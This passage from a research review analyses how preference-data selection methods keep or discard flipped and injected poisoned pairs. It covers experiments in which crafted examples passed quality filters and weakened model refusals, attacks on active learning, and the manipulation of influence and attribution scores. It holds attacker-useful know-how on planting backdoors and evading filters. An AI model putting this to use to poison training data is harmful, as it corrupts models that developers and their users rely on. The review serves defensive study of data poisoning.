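The closest evidence from preference data comes from Kusaka and colleagues, who tried their answer-lengthening attack on datasets of different sizes. Before they reduced the number of flips, the attack flipped 5% of the labels in each dataset. In the dataset of 73,907 pairs, with about 3,700 flips, answers grew by 25% to 44%. In the dataset of 160,800, with about 8,000 flips, they grew by 55% to 163%. This suggests that the number of flips matters, not just the rate, but the datasets contain different prompts and answers, which could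 easily account for the gap. Training also took more than twice as many steps on the larger dataset, because the models made three passes over each.

A proper test would be inexpensive. Pathmanathan and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 2 by flipping a few hundred well-chosen pairs out of 42,537. Someone could keep those flips and train with 4,000, 12,000 and 40,000 clean pairs, once with the number of passes fixed and once with the number of steps fixed. The number of flips would probably matter most when the passes are fixed, as in supervised fine-tuning. The attack may need more flips than in supervised fine-tuning, though, because Fu and colleagues and Wu, Hong and colleagues both found that their attacks worked less well in preference training. The clean pairs also include many harmful requests with the safer answer marked as chosen. These examples are the most likely to counteract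 the backdoor, and the main fine-tuning test by Souly and colleagues did not vary their number independently.

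## How selection methods rank a flipped pair

Some published selection methods keep the pairs with the smallest margins and so rank a clearly mislabeled pair near the top, while others keep large-margin or easy pairs and rank it near the bottom. Pruning by influence should also remove clearly mislabeled pairs. Selection by geometric coverage barely distinguishes a flipped pair from a correct one.

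These conclusions follow from the formulas and have had little direct testing. None of the papers behind the four main approaches to selecting preference pairs reports an experiment that plants flipped or injected pairs in the pool and counts how many the selector keeps. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which models were trained on the lowest-margin pairs or hard pairs were relabeled.

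Flipping a pair's label changes its margin from $m$ to $-m$, as long as the model that computes the margin did not train on the pair. The margin therefore changes most for pairs whose original labels were most obviously correct.

### Keeping the smallest margins

Qi and colleagues compute the margins with two outside models, one aligned and the other the same model before alignment, and keep the 10% to 15% of pairs with the lowest margins. On a collection of 77,000 pairs, scoring the pairs, selecting a tenth and training on it took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on all of them. Models trained with DPO on the selected tenth beat models trained on the full data in seven of eight comparisons, sometimes by very little. Reward models trained on selected pairs did slightly worse than those trained on the full data on three of four collections.

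The argument for small margins comes from the DPO loss, which gives a pair with margin $m$ a weight of $\sigma(-m)$. Among pairs with non-negative margins, the weight is largest at zero, so pairs with margins near zero should teach the model most. Qi and colleagues add that the model's uncertainty about which response is better also peaks at zero. They limit the argument to non-negative margins and call negative ones undesirable, because a negative margin suggests an inverted label.

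The selection rule sorts pairs by signed margin, lowest first, with no lower cut-off, so a pair with a margin of −2 comes before a pair with a margin of 0. Flipping the label of a pair with a margin of 2 changes its margin to −2, so the flipped pair would enter the training set before every pair with a margin near 0. The uncertainty argument doesn't support this order, because a model is as certain at −2 as at 2. Sorting by absolute value would have matched the theory better.

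In Qi and colleagues' experiments on SHP, a collection of 385,000 human comparisons, reward models trained on the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins scored 70.6% on a standard test, but those trained on the lowest 5% scored only 62.8%. Too little data is probably not the reason, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and models trained on 7,700 pairs from another collection scored 75.9%. Inverted labels among the lowest-margin pairs could explain the drop, but this is a guess, because Qi and colleagues do not report how many of the selected pairs had negative margins.

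An injected pair can rank anywhere, depending on what the attacker writes. If the chosen response is good and the rejected one is poor, the margin is large and the rule discards the pair. If the two responses differ only in a mention of some company, an outside scorer that doesn't favor or penalize the company gives a margin near zero, which puts the pair much closer to the front of the ranking. A trigger in the prompt should have little effect on the margin if the scorer wasn't trained on it.

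### Keeping the largest margins

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping pairs with large margins instead. They model each label as the true difference in reward plus a random error. Errors sometimes reverse the order of two responses, and these reversals shrink the trained reward parameters towards zero. Pairs with large margins are less likely to be reversed, so keeping them counteracts the shrinkage.

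Their method combines two margins. One comes from an existing reward model. The other is a DPO margin from a small language model that they train on 2,000 random pairs from the pool. They convert each margin $m_i$ into a rough probability $p_i$ that the label is correct, then combine the two:

$$p_i = \frac{\text{clip}(m_i, L, U) - L}{U - L}, \qquad P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

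The clip function replaces anything below $L$ with $L$ and anything above $U$ with $U$. Deng and colleagues set $L$ to −2 and choose $U$ from the data. If $U$ is 6, a clean pair with a margin of 4 from both models gets $p_1 = p_2 = 0.75$ and a combined score of 0.9. If an attacker flips the pair, both margins fall to −4, both probabilities become zero, and the pair drops to the bottom of the ranking. A margin of −2 or lower from one model is normally enough to put a pair there.

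An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 6,000 selected pairs, a tenth of the UltraFeedback collection, had a win rate of 19.1% on a chat benchmark, compared with 15.3% when trained on the whole collection. Training on the whole collection took about nine hours on four GPUs, so training on a tenth of it should take about one hour, plus scoring time.

Deng and colleagues also trained a smaller model on 2,000 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each resulting model won, as judged by GPT-4. The first three selected sets use the DPO margin alone.

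| Training pairs | Summaries | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 with the highest margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| 2,000 with margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| 2,000 with the lowest margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| 2,000 with the highest combined score | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| 2,000 at random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Whole collection | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Training on the lowest-margin pairs did serious damage on all three collections. Models also learned these pairs as quickly as the highest-margin pairs, judging by how fast the training loss fell. This is the closest we have to a measurement of what confident flips would do, but it exaggerates the effect of a real attack because the whole training set consisted of lowest-margin pairs. No one knows how many of these pairs had wrong labels.

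These results are hard to reconcile with those of Qi and colleagues, who also used UltraFeedback and found that the lowest tenth worked about as well as the full data or better. Deng and colleagues took only the lowest 3% or so, which is closer to the 5% at which the other method faltered on SHP. The scorers also differed. If the stronger, fully aligned scorer gave few pairs a clearly negative margin, its lowest tenth would consist mainly of pairs with margins near zero. Planted flips would change that by adding pairs with clearly negative margins.

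Selecting pairs with large margins keeps out flipped pairs but protects much less against injected ones. An attacker can write a helpful answer that praises a company and pair it with a lazy one, and both scorers may reasonably prefer the helpful answer. Clean reward models usually preferred the attacker's response on one of the two datasets that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned. Deng and colleagues found that the two kinds of margin are only weakly related, so combining two scorers makes the attack somewhat harder. But most scorers still rate a good answer highly when it contains an advertisement.

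### An illustration with normal margins

A hypothetical example illustrates the size of these effects. Suppose an attacker flips 600 pairs at random in a pool of 60,000, or 1%. An outside scorer gives clean pairs normally distributed margins with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so it agrees with 84% of the clean labels. Because flipping reverses the sign of the margin, flipped pairs have a mean of −1 and the same standard deviation.

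To keep the lowest tenth, the developer needs a cut-off $t$ that satisfies

$$0.99\,\Phi(t-1) + 0.01\,\Phi(t+1) = 0.10$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The solution is about −0.32. Some 75% of the flipped pairs fall below it, compared with 9% of the clean ones. The table applies the same calculation to other rules.

| Rule | Pairs kept | Flipped pairs kept | Poison rate | Enrichment factor |
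|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 5% | 3,000 | about 370 | 12% | 12 |
| Lowest 10% | 6,000 | about 450 | 7.5% | 7.5 |
| 10% nearest to zero | 6,000 | 60 | 1% | 1 |
| Random 10% | 6,000 | about 60 | about 1% | about 1 |
| Highest 50% | 30,000 | about 14 | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| Highest 10% | 6,000 | 0 or 1 | 0.005% | 0.005 |

Keeping pairs from one end of the margin ranking rather than the other changes the poison rate by a factor of more than 1,000. Ranking by the absolute value of the margin would leave the poison rate unchanged, because a flip changes only the margin's sign. The small-margin rule would therefore lose its bias towards flipped pairs if it kept the pairs with margins closest to zero, whether positive or negative.

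The tenth of pairs with the smallest margins contains fewer flipped pairs than the full pool, about 450 instead of 600. For a backdoor that depends on the number of poisoned pairs, keeping only this tenth leaves the developer slightly better off than no selection but much worse off than keeping a random tenth. For an attack on everyday answers, where the proportion of poisoned pairs matters more, the small-margin rule is clearly worse than no selection.

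A more accurate scorer makes the small-margin rule more dangerous. With a mean clean margin of 2, the scorer matches 98% of clean labels, and the lowest tenth contains nearly all 600 flips, a poison rate of almost 10%. With a mean of 0.5, it matches 69%, and the poison rate is 3.8%. Keeping the highest tenth would still cut the rate to 0.11% with this weaker scorer. The 69% figure may be more realistic, since the reward models of Baumgärtner and colleagues matched about 72% of ordinary test labels.

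An attacker who chooses which pairs to flip does even better against the small-margin rule. If the attacker flips the 600 pairs with the highest clean margins, which Pathmanathan and colleagues found most damaging in DPO, all 600 fall in the lowest tenth. This gives the maximum enrichment factor of 10. The large-margin rule would discard them all. To get a flip past that rule, the attacker would have to choose a pair in which the scorer had rated the rejected response well above the chosen one. Only about 30 pairs in this pool qualify, and flipping them would mostly make their labels agree with the scorer's ranking.

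The model also shows how suspicious a single low margin should be. The odds that a pair with margin $m$ is flipped are

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\,e^{-2m}$$

which gives a probability of 1% at a margin of 0, about 36% at −2 and about 80% at −3. Most pairs with mildly negative margins are therefore honest. Real margins are not normally distributed, and Deng and colleagues found them bunched around zero, so the exact percentages should not be taken seriously. The direction of the effect depends only on the scorer being right more often than wrong.

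### Hard pairs and wrong labels

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Selective DPO, which discards pairs that are too difficult for the model. The method randomly splits the pool into halves and trains a model on each half. It does this three times, which gives six scoring models. Each pair's score is its average DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, under the three models that did not train on it. Training then uses the half of the pool with the lowest scores, in order from easy to hard.

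For a single scoring model, a low loss means a high margin, so the rule keeps the half of the pairs with the highest margins. A pair with a margin of 2 has a loss of 0.13, and flipping it raises the loss to 2.13. Nearly all confident flips should therefore fall in the discarded half. In the illustration, the rule keeps about 14 of the 600.

Selective DPO raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a chat benchmark from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9%. It doesn't save computing for a developer who trains one model, because six runs on half the data take as much computing as three on all of it, and the final run adds the equivalent of half a full run. A smaller scoring model would reduce the computing needed, but when Gao and colleagues tried this, the selected data worked less well.

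They also tested whether hard pairs are simply mislabeled. In a collection of about 7,000 pairs, they swapped the labels of the hardest 40% and trained again, in order from easy to hard. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs. In another test, they used a reward model to find UltraFeedback labels that looked wrong and swapped them, but win rates rose by only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. They conclude that difficulty is a bigger problem than wrong labels.

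That conclusion is reasonable for hard pairs in general, but the swapping test is a weak way to look for mislabeled ones, because swapping a whole group of labels also makes the correct ones wrong. If a fifth of all labels in a pool were wrong and margins followed the two curves of the illustration, about 46% of the hardest 40% of pairs would be mislabeled. Swapping all of their labels would raise that share to about 54%, so the test can fail even when wrong labels are very common.

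Better evidence suggests that most hard pairs are correctly labeled. Gao and colleagues trained models of three sizes and found that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the smallest to 81% for the largest. If hard pairs were mostly mislabeled, there would be no obvious reason for larger models to benefit from more of them. The researchers also read examples near the point where performance started to fall. These were correctly labeled but involved long sums or translation into Filipino. Two of the three hardest pairs, however, appeared to be mislabeled.

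So "hard" covers at least two kinds of pair, and wrong labels seem to be concentrated among the hardest. Dropping the hardest half should therefore help protect a developer, since planted flips with large original margins would also be there. A developer with a larger model would be less well protected, because keeping 81% of the illustrative pool instead of 64% raises the share of flips that survive from about 5% to about 14%.

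Discarding hard pairs can also help an attacker by removing honest data on difficult subjects. Selective DPO removed so much mathematics that the Mistral model's score on a test of school maths problems fell to 14.5%, from 30.4% with ordinary DPO. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought it back to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the fall to answers in the wrong format. Still, if a selector removes most of the honest pairs on a subject, an attacker who injects easy-looking pairs on it has fewer to outweigh, and this would be hard to see in the overall poison rate.

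### Influence on a trusted set

An influence-based selector estimates how each training pair changes the model's loss on a separate set of validation pairs. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, use the score

$$\mathcal{I}(z,v) = -\,g_v^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

where $g_z$ and $g_v$ are the loss gradients of training pair $z$ and validation pair $v$, and $H$ is the Hessian. A positive score means that giving $z$ more weight would raise the loss on $v$. They average the score over 100 validation pairs and discard the training pairs with the highest averages.

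A flip has a simple effect on this score. It changes the factor in front of the pair's margin gradient from $-\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(m)$, a ratio of $-e^m$, so at fixed model parameters

$$\mathcal{I}(\text{flipped } z, v) = -e^{m}\,\mathcal{I}(z,v)$$

This holds for neural networks as well as linear models. If a helpful pair has a margin of 2, flipping it makes it harmful and multiplies the size of its influence by 7.4. Influence pruning should therefore remove flips of pairs with large margins early, as long as some validation pairs involve the same behaviour.

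Backdoors and injected pairs are harder to catch this way. If no validation prompt contains the trigger, the part of the gradient that links the trigger to the bad behaviour gets a score near zero. A flipped label on a dangerous request may still stand out, because the preferred answer in validation pairs about dangerous requests is a refusal. A polite answer that mentions a company would probably rank in the middle and stay in the dataset.

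The measured benefit so far is small. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. Removing the worst 10% of pairs raised test accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. They had also removed the original posts to save computation, and many wrong labels would be impossible for the model to recognise without the text being summarised.

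A score that replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix takes less compute than influence. It did about as well as random removal at finding harmful pairs, but better than influence at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs it rated most helpful lowered the reward model's accuracy to chance. A developer who wants to keep a few useful pairs may therefore need a different score from one who wants to remove a few bad ones.

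The amount removed also limits how much the poison rate can rise. If a developer discards a tenth of the pool and keeps every poisoned pair, the rate rises by a factor of only 1.11. Keeping just the top few percent could in principle raise it much more, but pairs with no measurable effect on the validation set would no longer pass. *PRISM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects this way for supervised fine-tuning, keeping 5% of about 270,000 examples. It gives more weight to target examples whose desired response already has a high probability under the model. On a preference pool, a rule like this should exclude confident flips and irrelevant injected pairs, but an attacker who knew the target examples could write pairs to match them.

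### Coverage of directions

*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) selects pairs that differ from one another. It kept 30,000 (11.6%) of the 259,000 pairs pooled from five safety collections. One 3-billion-parameter model trained on this selection resisted 96.6% of attacks on average, compared with 97.7% when trained on the full data and 81.1% when trained on a random selection of the same size. The whole process was 6.4 to 6.8 times as fast as training on everything.

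The method represents a pair by the vector $z$, the model's average internal representation of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. It then finds the 50 directions along which these vectors vary most in the largest collection, and adds directions specific to the other collections. The pair's features are the squares of the components of $z$ along these directions. When selecting pairs, it favours those with large features and penalises those whose features resemble the features of pairs already picked.

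Flipping a label changes $z$ into $-z$. For any direction $b$,

$$(b^\top(-z))^2 = (b^\top z)^2$$

so the main features stay exactly the same. The squares discard the sign, even though Zhang and colleagues present the method as a way of preserving the direction of each preference. The collection-specific features can change a little, because the method reduces them for pairs far from their collection's average, and a flip can alter that distance.

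By this reasoning, random flips should be selected at about the same rate as other pairs, leaving the poison rate near its original level. Flips of pairs whose responses differ greatly should be selected more often, because their features are large. In the log-linear theory, such pairs can also shift the model the most. The selector can treat a flipped pair and a clean pair about the same behaviour as duplicates, and may keep only the flipped one.

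Coverage could also favour rare directions, which might include those of injected pairs, because an unfamiliar pair adds more coverage than a near-duplicate. But a direction that only a few hundred pairs share is unlikely to be among the top 50 in a collection of 130,000, and a pair that lies outside all the retained directions has small features. The method also reduces the influence of unusual pairs in the collection-specific directions. The risk is greater in small collections. The smallest of the five has 5,721 pairs, so 300 similar injected pairs would make up about 5% of it and could create a retained direction.

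### A selector that learns from the poisoned pool

The mirror-image argument assumes that the scorer learned nothing from the poison. Qi and colleagues come closest to meeting this assumption, because their scorers are existing models from outside the pool. But public models are often trained on public preference datasets, so a poisoned dataset could influence even an outside scorer before the developer downloads it. Qi and colleagues warn that selected data may inherit the flaws of a biased or poorly aligned scorer.

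Random flips at a rate of 1% would hardly affect a scorer trained on the pool, but flips that share a trigger can teach it that the attacker's label is correct whenever the trigger appears. In the illustration, suppose this adds 4 to the margin of every poisoned pair, which moves their mean from −1 to 3. The poison rates under the two rules then swap, to 7.5% in the highest tenth and 0.005% in the lowest. If the shift is only 2, poisoned pairs have the same distribution of margins as clean ones, and neither rule changes the poison rate.

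Scoring each pair with models that did not train on it, as Gao and colleagues do, prevents a scorer from memorising that pair, but the scorer can still learn a pattern that many poisoned pairs share. With 600 triggered flips in the pool, each scoring model would train on about 300 and then score the others. It is uncertain whether 300 are enough to teach the pattern, because Gao and colleagues train their scoring models for only one pass over the data, and the backdoor that Pathmanathan and colleagues planted with about 200 chosen flips needed more than two passes.

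Deng and colleagues' small scorer is less exposed. Its 2,000 random training pairs would include about 20 of the 600 flips, probably too few to teach it a backdoor. The separate reward model adds protection if it comes from a different source. A scorer can thus be trained too weakly to pick up a backdoor but well enough to recognise most wrong labels, which is one reason to train selectors on small random samples.

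Separating the labels by quality is another way to limit the damage. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use datasets with separate labels for different qualities of a response. They train one small reward model per quality, then check each pair against the models for the other qualities and keep the 30% with the most agreement. If an attacker flips labels for only one quality, the reward models for the others never train on those flips, so their scores should contradict the flipped labels. An uploader who supplies the labels for every quality can poison all the reward models together, and their agreement would then help the attacker.

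## Experiments that pass poisoned data through a selector

Selectors remove most openly harmful examples but keep nearly all the examples an attacker has written to score well. Researchers have tested this by planting poisoned data in a pool, running a selector and training a model on what remained. In the strictest test, selection raised the poison rate almost to the maximum possible. The effect on the trained model was less consistent, partly because a developer who removes clean data usually also trains for fewer steps. Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning or image classification. Nobody seems to have built preference pairs to pass a selector and then trained on the pairs it kept.

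### Openly harmful and crafted examples

The most complete test, by Li and colleagues, used supervised fine-tuning. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 clean ones from Dolly, a public collection of about 15,000 human-written questions and answers. DataMan, a small language model that rates text quality, then removed between 0% and 90% of the mixture, lowest scores first. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models on the remainder, and GPT-4o-mini rated each model's responses to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5 (most harmful).

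The attack used no trigger and aimed to make a model comply with harmful requests in general. One set of poisoned examples was openly harmful. Another, the crafted set, looked mostly harmless and scored well with the selector but still weakened the model's refusals.

| Model | Training data | Harm, unfiltered | Harm, 90% removed | Poison kept at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Clean only | 2.25 | 1.65 | none planted |
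| Llama 2 | With openly harmful examples | 4.42 | 1.87 | 0% |
| Llama 2 | With crafted examples | 2.55 | 3.30 | 91% |
| Llama 3 | Clean only | 2.74 | 1.73 | none planted |
| Llama 3 | With openly harmful examples | 4.64 | 1.69 | 0% |
| Llama 3 | With crafted examples | 3.94 | 4.01 | 91% |
| Qwen2 | Clean only | 2.20 | 1.69 | none planted |
| Qwen2 | With openly harmful examples | 4.36 | 1.69 | 0% |
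| Qwen2 | With crafted examples | 3.42 | 3.43 | 92% |

Selection defended very well against openly harmful examples. DataMan discarded 70 of the 100 when it removed a tenth of the mixture, and 94 when it removed 30%. But it kept every crafted example until it had removed at least half of the data, and still had 91 or 92 of them after removing 90%. Only 200 examples remained at that point, so the poison rate had risen from 5% to about 45%, an enrichment factor of about 9 out of a possible 10. A random tenth of the mixture would have contained about 10 poisoned examples.

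A separate safety check with LlamaGuard, a model that screens text for harmful content, would also have missed most of the crafted examples. It flagged only 7 of the 100 crafted examples, compared with 87 of the 100 openly harmful ones.

Although the poison rate rose ninefold, harm clearly increased on only one of the three models. With 90% of the data removed, no openly harmful examples were left, yet Llama 2 scored 0.22 above the clean control. Both versions had trained only on clean data, so the scores are probably precise to no better than about 0.2. For crafted examples, the increase of 0.75 on Llama 2 is well outside that range, while the increases of 0.07 on Llama 3 and 0.01 on Qwen2 are within it.

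### What else changes when 90% of the data go

The attack looks stronger when compared with the clean control than it does from the raw scores alone. Fine-tuning on ordinary Dolly examples itself weakens refusals, and it raised Llama 2's harm score from 1.13 to 2.25. Removing 90% of the clean data reduced this side effect on all three models, but harm scores with the crafted examples stayed level or rose. Their extra harm over the control therefore grew from 0.30 to 1.65 on Llama 2, from 1.20 to 2.28 on Llama 3 and from 1.22 to 1.74 on Qwen2.

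Subtracting the control assumes that the two kinds of damage add up, which cannot be exactly true on a scale that stops at 5. But the extra harm grew by at least 0.5 on all three models, so the direction of the change is fairly reliable.

The cause is harder to pin down, because filtering changed the poison rate, the mix of clean examples and the length of training all at once. The remaining clean examples were the ones DataMan rated highest, and they may affect refusals differently from typical ones. Li and colleagues also made five passes over the data at every filtering rate, so keeping a tenth of the data reduced the number of training steps to about a tenth. Without filtering, the model was trained on poisoned examples 500 times and clean examples 9,500 times. With a tenth of the data kept, those counts fell to about 455 and 545.

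Exposure to poison hardly changed, so the extra harm must come from the loss of clean data in some form. This is the result expected from the simplified argument about gradient training for an attack without a trigger. It is a little surprising that the clean data diluted the attack here, because Li and colleagues had removed refusals and other safety examples, leaving ordinary questions and answers. On Llama 2, the crafted examples alone gave a harm score of 3.58, and adding the 1,900 clean ones lowered it to 2.55.

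Li and colleagues also varied the number of clean examples from 900 to 2,900 while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed. More clean data meant less harm, even after 90% filtering, though the benefit levelled off as the clean set grew. If DataMan kept about 90 poisoned examples each time, they made up about 90% of the filtered data with the smallest clean set and 30% with the largest. Judging by the control, longer training on more clean data should by itself have raised harm, so the fall is decent evidence that the poison rate matters for this attack.

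The openly harmful examples provide a smaller test, which Li and colleagues do not discuss. DataMan kept six of them whether it removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the data, while the clean examples fell from 1,394 to 594. The poison rate therefore rose from 0.4% to 1%. Harm above the control fell from 0.22 to 0.15 on Llama 2 and from 0.49 to 0.36 on Qwen2, but rose from 0.44 to 0.85 on Llama 3. With so few poisoned examples, the higher rate had no consistent effect.

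A few more training runs would separate the causes. They would combine the 91 surviving poisoned examples with 109 top-rated clean examples, 109 random clean examples, or all 1,900 clean examples. Each mix would need two runs, one with a fixed number of passes over the data and one with a fixed number of training steps.

### Surviving selection is not enough

An attack can fail even when the selector keeps most of its examples. Li and colleagues crafted another set of examples from harmless material, and DataMan kept 83% to 85% of them at 90% filtering. The retained examples made up about 42% of the final training data. Harm was 0.55 above the control on Llama 2 and 0.63 above it on Llama 3, but slightly below it on Qwen2. Judged by the enrichment factor alone, this attack would have seemed almost as dangerous as the stronger one.

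Some harmless-looking examples in ordinary data also weaken refusals, and earlier researchers had developed two methods for finding them. Nobody wrote these examples to pass a selector, but DataMan kept 12% to 39% of them when it filtered out 90% of the data, more than the 10% that random selection would keep. The models trained on them scored at most 0.4 above the control.

An attacker can also use examples that are more harmful but less likely to survive filtering. Li and colleagues tested a less polished version of their attack, in which 42% of the examples had the top quality score, compared with 91% in the full version. These examples were more harmful when used alone, with a harm score of 4.30 on Llama 2. After 90% filtering, they produced a harm score of 3.21, nearly the same as the full version's 3.30, though probably far fewer of them survived.

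### How much the attacker must know about the selector

To craft their examples, Li and colleagues needed to score text with the developer's selector and compute gradients on the model the developer would fine-tune. Most outsiders would not have this access unless the developer used public models for both. But the attack still worked when the researchers relaxed each requirement.

Examples crafted against DataMan also passed QuRater and DEITA, two other quality selectors, at much higher rates than openly harmful examples did. The crafted examples that passed still weakened refusals. Those crafted with Llama 2 produced harm scores of 4.05 on Llama 3 and 2.85 on Qwen2 after 90% filtering. On larger versions of Llama 2, filtering even increased the harm score, from 3.37 to 3.92 with 13 billion parameters and from 2.08 to 2.93 with 70 billion. Li and colleagues compare the larger models with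 their state before fine-tuning, not with a clean control, so part of that harm may come from the ordinary data.

A short theorem in the same paper suggests why quality scores are easy to satisfy. Let $Q$ be the quality score and $\tau$ the score needed to survive. Suppose an attacker turns benign examples into poisoned ones and changes each score by at most $\delta$. Then

$$\Pr[Q(\text{poisoned}) \ge \tau] \;\ge\; \Pr[Q(\text{benign}) \ge \tau + \delta]$$

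The proof is that a benign example scoring at least $\delta$ above the threshold still passes if poisoning lowers its score by at most $\delta$. So if many benign examples pass by that margin, many of their poisoned versions must pass too, whatever threshold the developer picks.

The theorem guarantees little under the strictest filtering, though. DataMan's highest score is 5. In the experiment, 91% of crafted examples scored 5 and 91% were kept on Llama 2, which suggests that the cut-off was close to 5. With a cut-off that high, the right-hand side is zero if rewriting can lower an example's score by one point. The theorem also covers only poison made from benign examples, while the most effective poison in the experiment was made from harmful ones.

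Some attackers may not need to know anything about the selector. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tests filters for pretraining data on Poison Fountain, a source of text meant to corrupt AI models. The quality classifier behind DCLM-baseline, a public pretraining dataset, scored 42.6% of this text above its threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. If the classifier alone decided what to keep, Poison Fountain text would become about 3.8 times as common relative to those pages. This kind of classifier scores text on how it reads, so false text can pass if it is well written.

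That is not true of every kind of poison. The same paper ran the filters on data from three published poisoning attacks and on clean versions of the same data. The shares of poisoned and clean data that survived never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, so the filters neither concentrated the poison much nor removed it.

### Selectors that prefer uncertain examples

Other selectors choose examples that are difficult for a model. In active learning, the model selects the unlabelled examples it is least certain about, and people label only those. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on this process in image classifiers. The attack aimed to plant a backdoor using images that people would label correctly, so there were no wrong labels to notice.

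The experiment started with a trained classifier and a pool of distorted images that it had misclassified. In each of ten rounds, the selector picked 1% of the pool, the true labels stood in for human ones, and the classifier trained on everything picked so far. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 0.5% of the pool was poisoned, or about 50 of 10,000 images. The table shows how many poisoned images each selection rule picked and how well the backdoor then worked.

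| Selection rule | Poisoned images picked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 9% | 16% |
| Smallest gap between the two likeliest classes | 36% | 30% |
| Most even spread of probability over all classes (entropy) | 89% | 44% |
| Lowest probability for the likeliest class | 96% | 48% |

With the last rule, about 48 of the 1,000 selected images were poisoned, compared with about 4 under random selection. The backdoor worked as well as it did when the researchers forced all the poisoned images into the first round, which gave 46%. Every rule selected the same number of images, so this comparison avoids the training-length problem in Li and colleagues' work. However, both the poison count and the poison rate differ between the rules, so the comparison can't show which mattered.

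The paper's highest success rate, 94%, was on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with 1% of the pool poisoned. The attack already succeeded 84% of the time with random selection, so targeting the selector added only about 10 points. With a different type of trigger on the same collection, two of the selection rules picked more than two-thirds of the poisoned images, but the attack success rate stayed at 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

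This attack requires far more exact knowledge than the attack on quality scores, because the attacker needs the classifier's parameters from just before selection. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the images with a classifier that had a different architecture, or only different random starting values, both retention and attack success fell to about the level of random selection. Several standard techniques for making attacks transfer did not help. Models that perform equally well are uncertain about different images, whereas quality selectors tend to give high scores to the same kind of writing.

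Because a preference pair has only two possible outcomes, the three uncertainty rules (entropy, the gap between the outcomes' probabilities, and the probability of the likelier outcome) all rank pairs by how close the margin is to zero. Flipping a pair's label doesn't change its rank, but an attacker who could write pairs with margins close to zero on the developer's own scorer would still get them selected.

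### Inflated importance scores

Influence functions are one kind of data attribution method, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's outputs. Developers could use these scores to select data or to pay the people who supply the data. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng et al., 2024) studies a dishonest contributor who wants a larger share of the payments. The contributor makes small changes to real examples and can't alter anyone else's data or the scoring.

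In their set-up, the 100 highest-scoring training examples for each test example earn their owners a fixed payment. A typical test involved 100 manipulated images in a training set of 11,000. The attack increased the contributor's share of the payments by a factor of 1.85 to 6.43. The share rose from 0.95% to 1.76% in the least successful case and from 0.98% to 6.31% in the most successful. Random changes of the same size had little or no effect, so the attack worked because the changes were targeted.

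The tests used three attribution methods, including influence functions, and most were on image classification. In the one test on text, which used a small model trained on Shakespeare, the contributor's share grew from 0.35% to 0.92%.

Wang, Deng and colleagues tested two versions of the attack, which differ in what the contributor knows. In the first, the contributor knows what kind of data the developer uses and how training works, and can train their own similar models. In the second, the contributor can only send inputs to an earlier version of the developer's model and observe its predictions. The second version produced both the largest and the smallest gains. Neither version requires access to the scores.

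Both versions depend on the training data staying mostly the same from one update to the next. For influence functions, Wang, Deng and colleagues prove that changing $k$ of $n$ training examples shifts the scores on the order of $k/n$, if the loss is smooth and its derivatives are bounded. In their main tests, about 1,000 of the 11,000 examples were new, so scores estimated on the old model remained a good guide. The scores would be harder to predict if a developer collected a small, mostly new dataset each time.

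These results are only indirect evidence about selection, because the experiment measured payments, not whether a selector kept the manipulated examples or whether they harmed the model. A selector that keeps the highest-scoring examples should keep manipulated ones more often. The attack exploits the high scores that many attribution methods give unusual examples, but a selector might dilute this effect by averaging scores over a whole validation set. Wang, Deng and colleagues also advise an attacker against changing labels, because mislabeled examples tend to damage the model and receive negative scores. This is consistent with the influence formula for flipped preference pairs.

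### When the scorer is dishonest

All the attackers so far supply data that must pass a selector someone else runs honestly. An attacker who computes the selection scores has a much easier task, because they don't need to alter the data. Developers face this risk when they download influence scores, a reward model or an already selected subset.

*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) considers such a party, which trains a model, computes influence scores on it, and wants a chosen training example to rank first. The party subtly alters the model but leaves the training data, test data and influence formula unchanged.

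The experiments used simple classifiers built on fixed image features, with 50 randomly chosen target examples for each of three image collections. The attack moved 64% to 88% of the targets to first place while lowering test accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. Without that limit, the best result was 94%, with a loss of 5.4 points. Simply giving the target more weight in training never moved it to first place. The paper also proves that there are some examples whose influence can't be changed by any choice of model.

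An attacker who made up influence scores would be easier to catch than one who corrupted the model and then computed the scores correctly. Honest scores for these classifiers have a mathematical structure that an outsider can check by submitting enough test examples, and scores computed correctly on a corrupted model pass that check. Yadav and colleagues argue that detecting the manipulation requires access to the training process or its logs. Their classifiers had at most about 206,000 parameters, so it is uncertain how well the attack would work on a language model.

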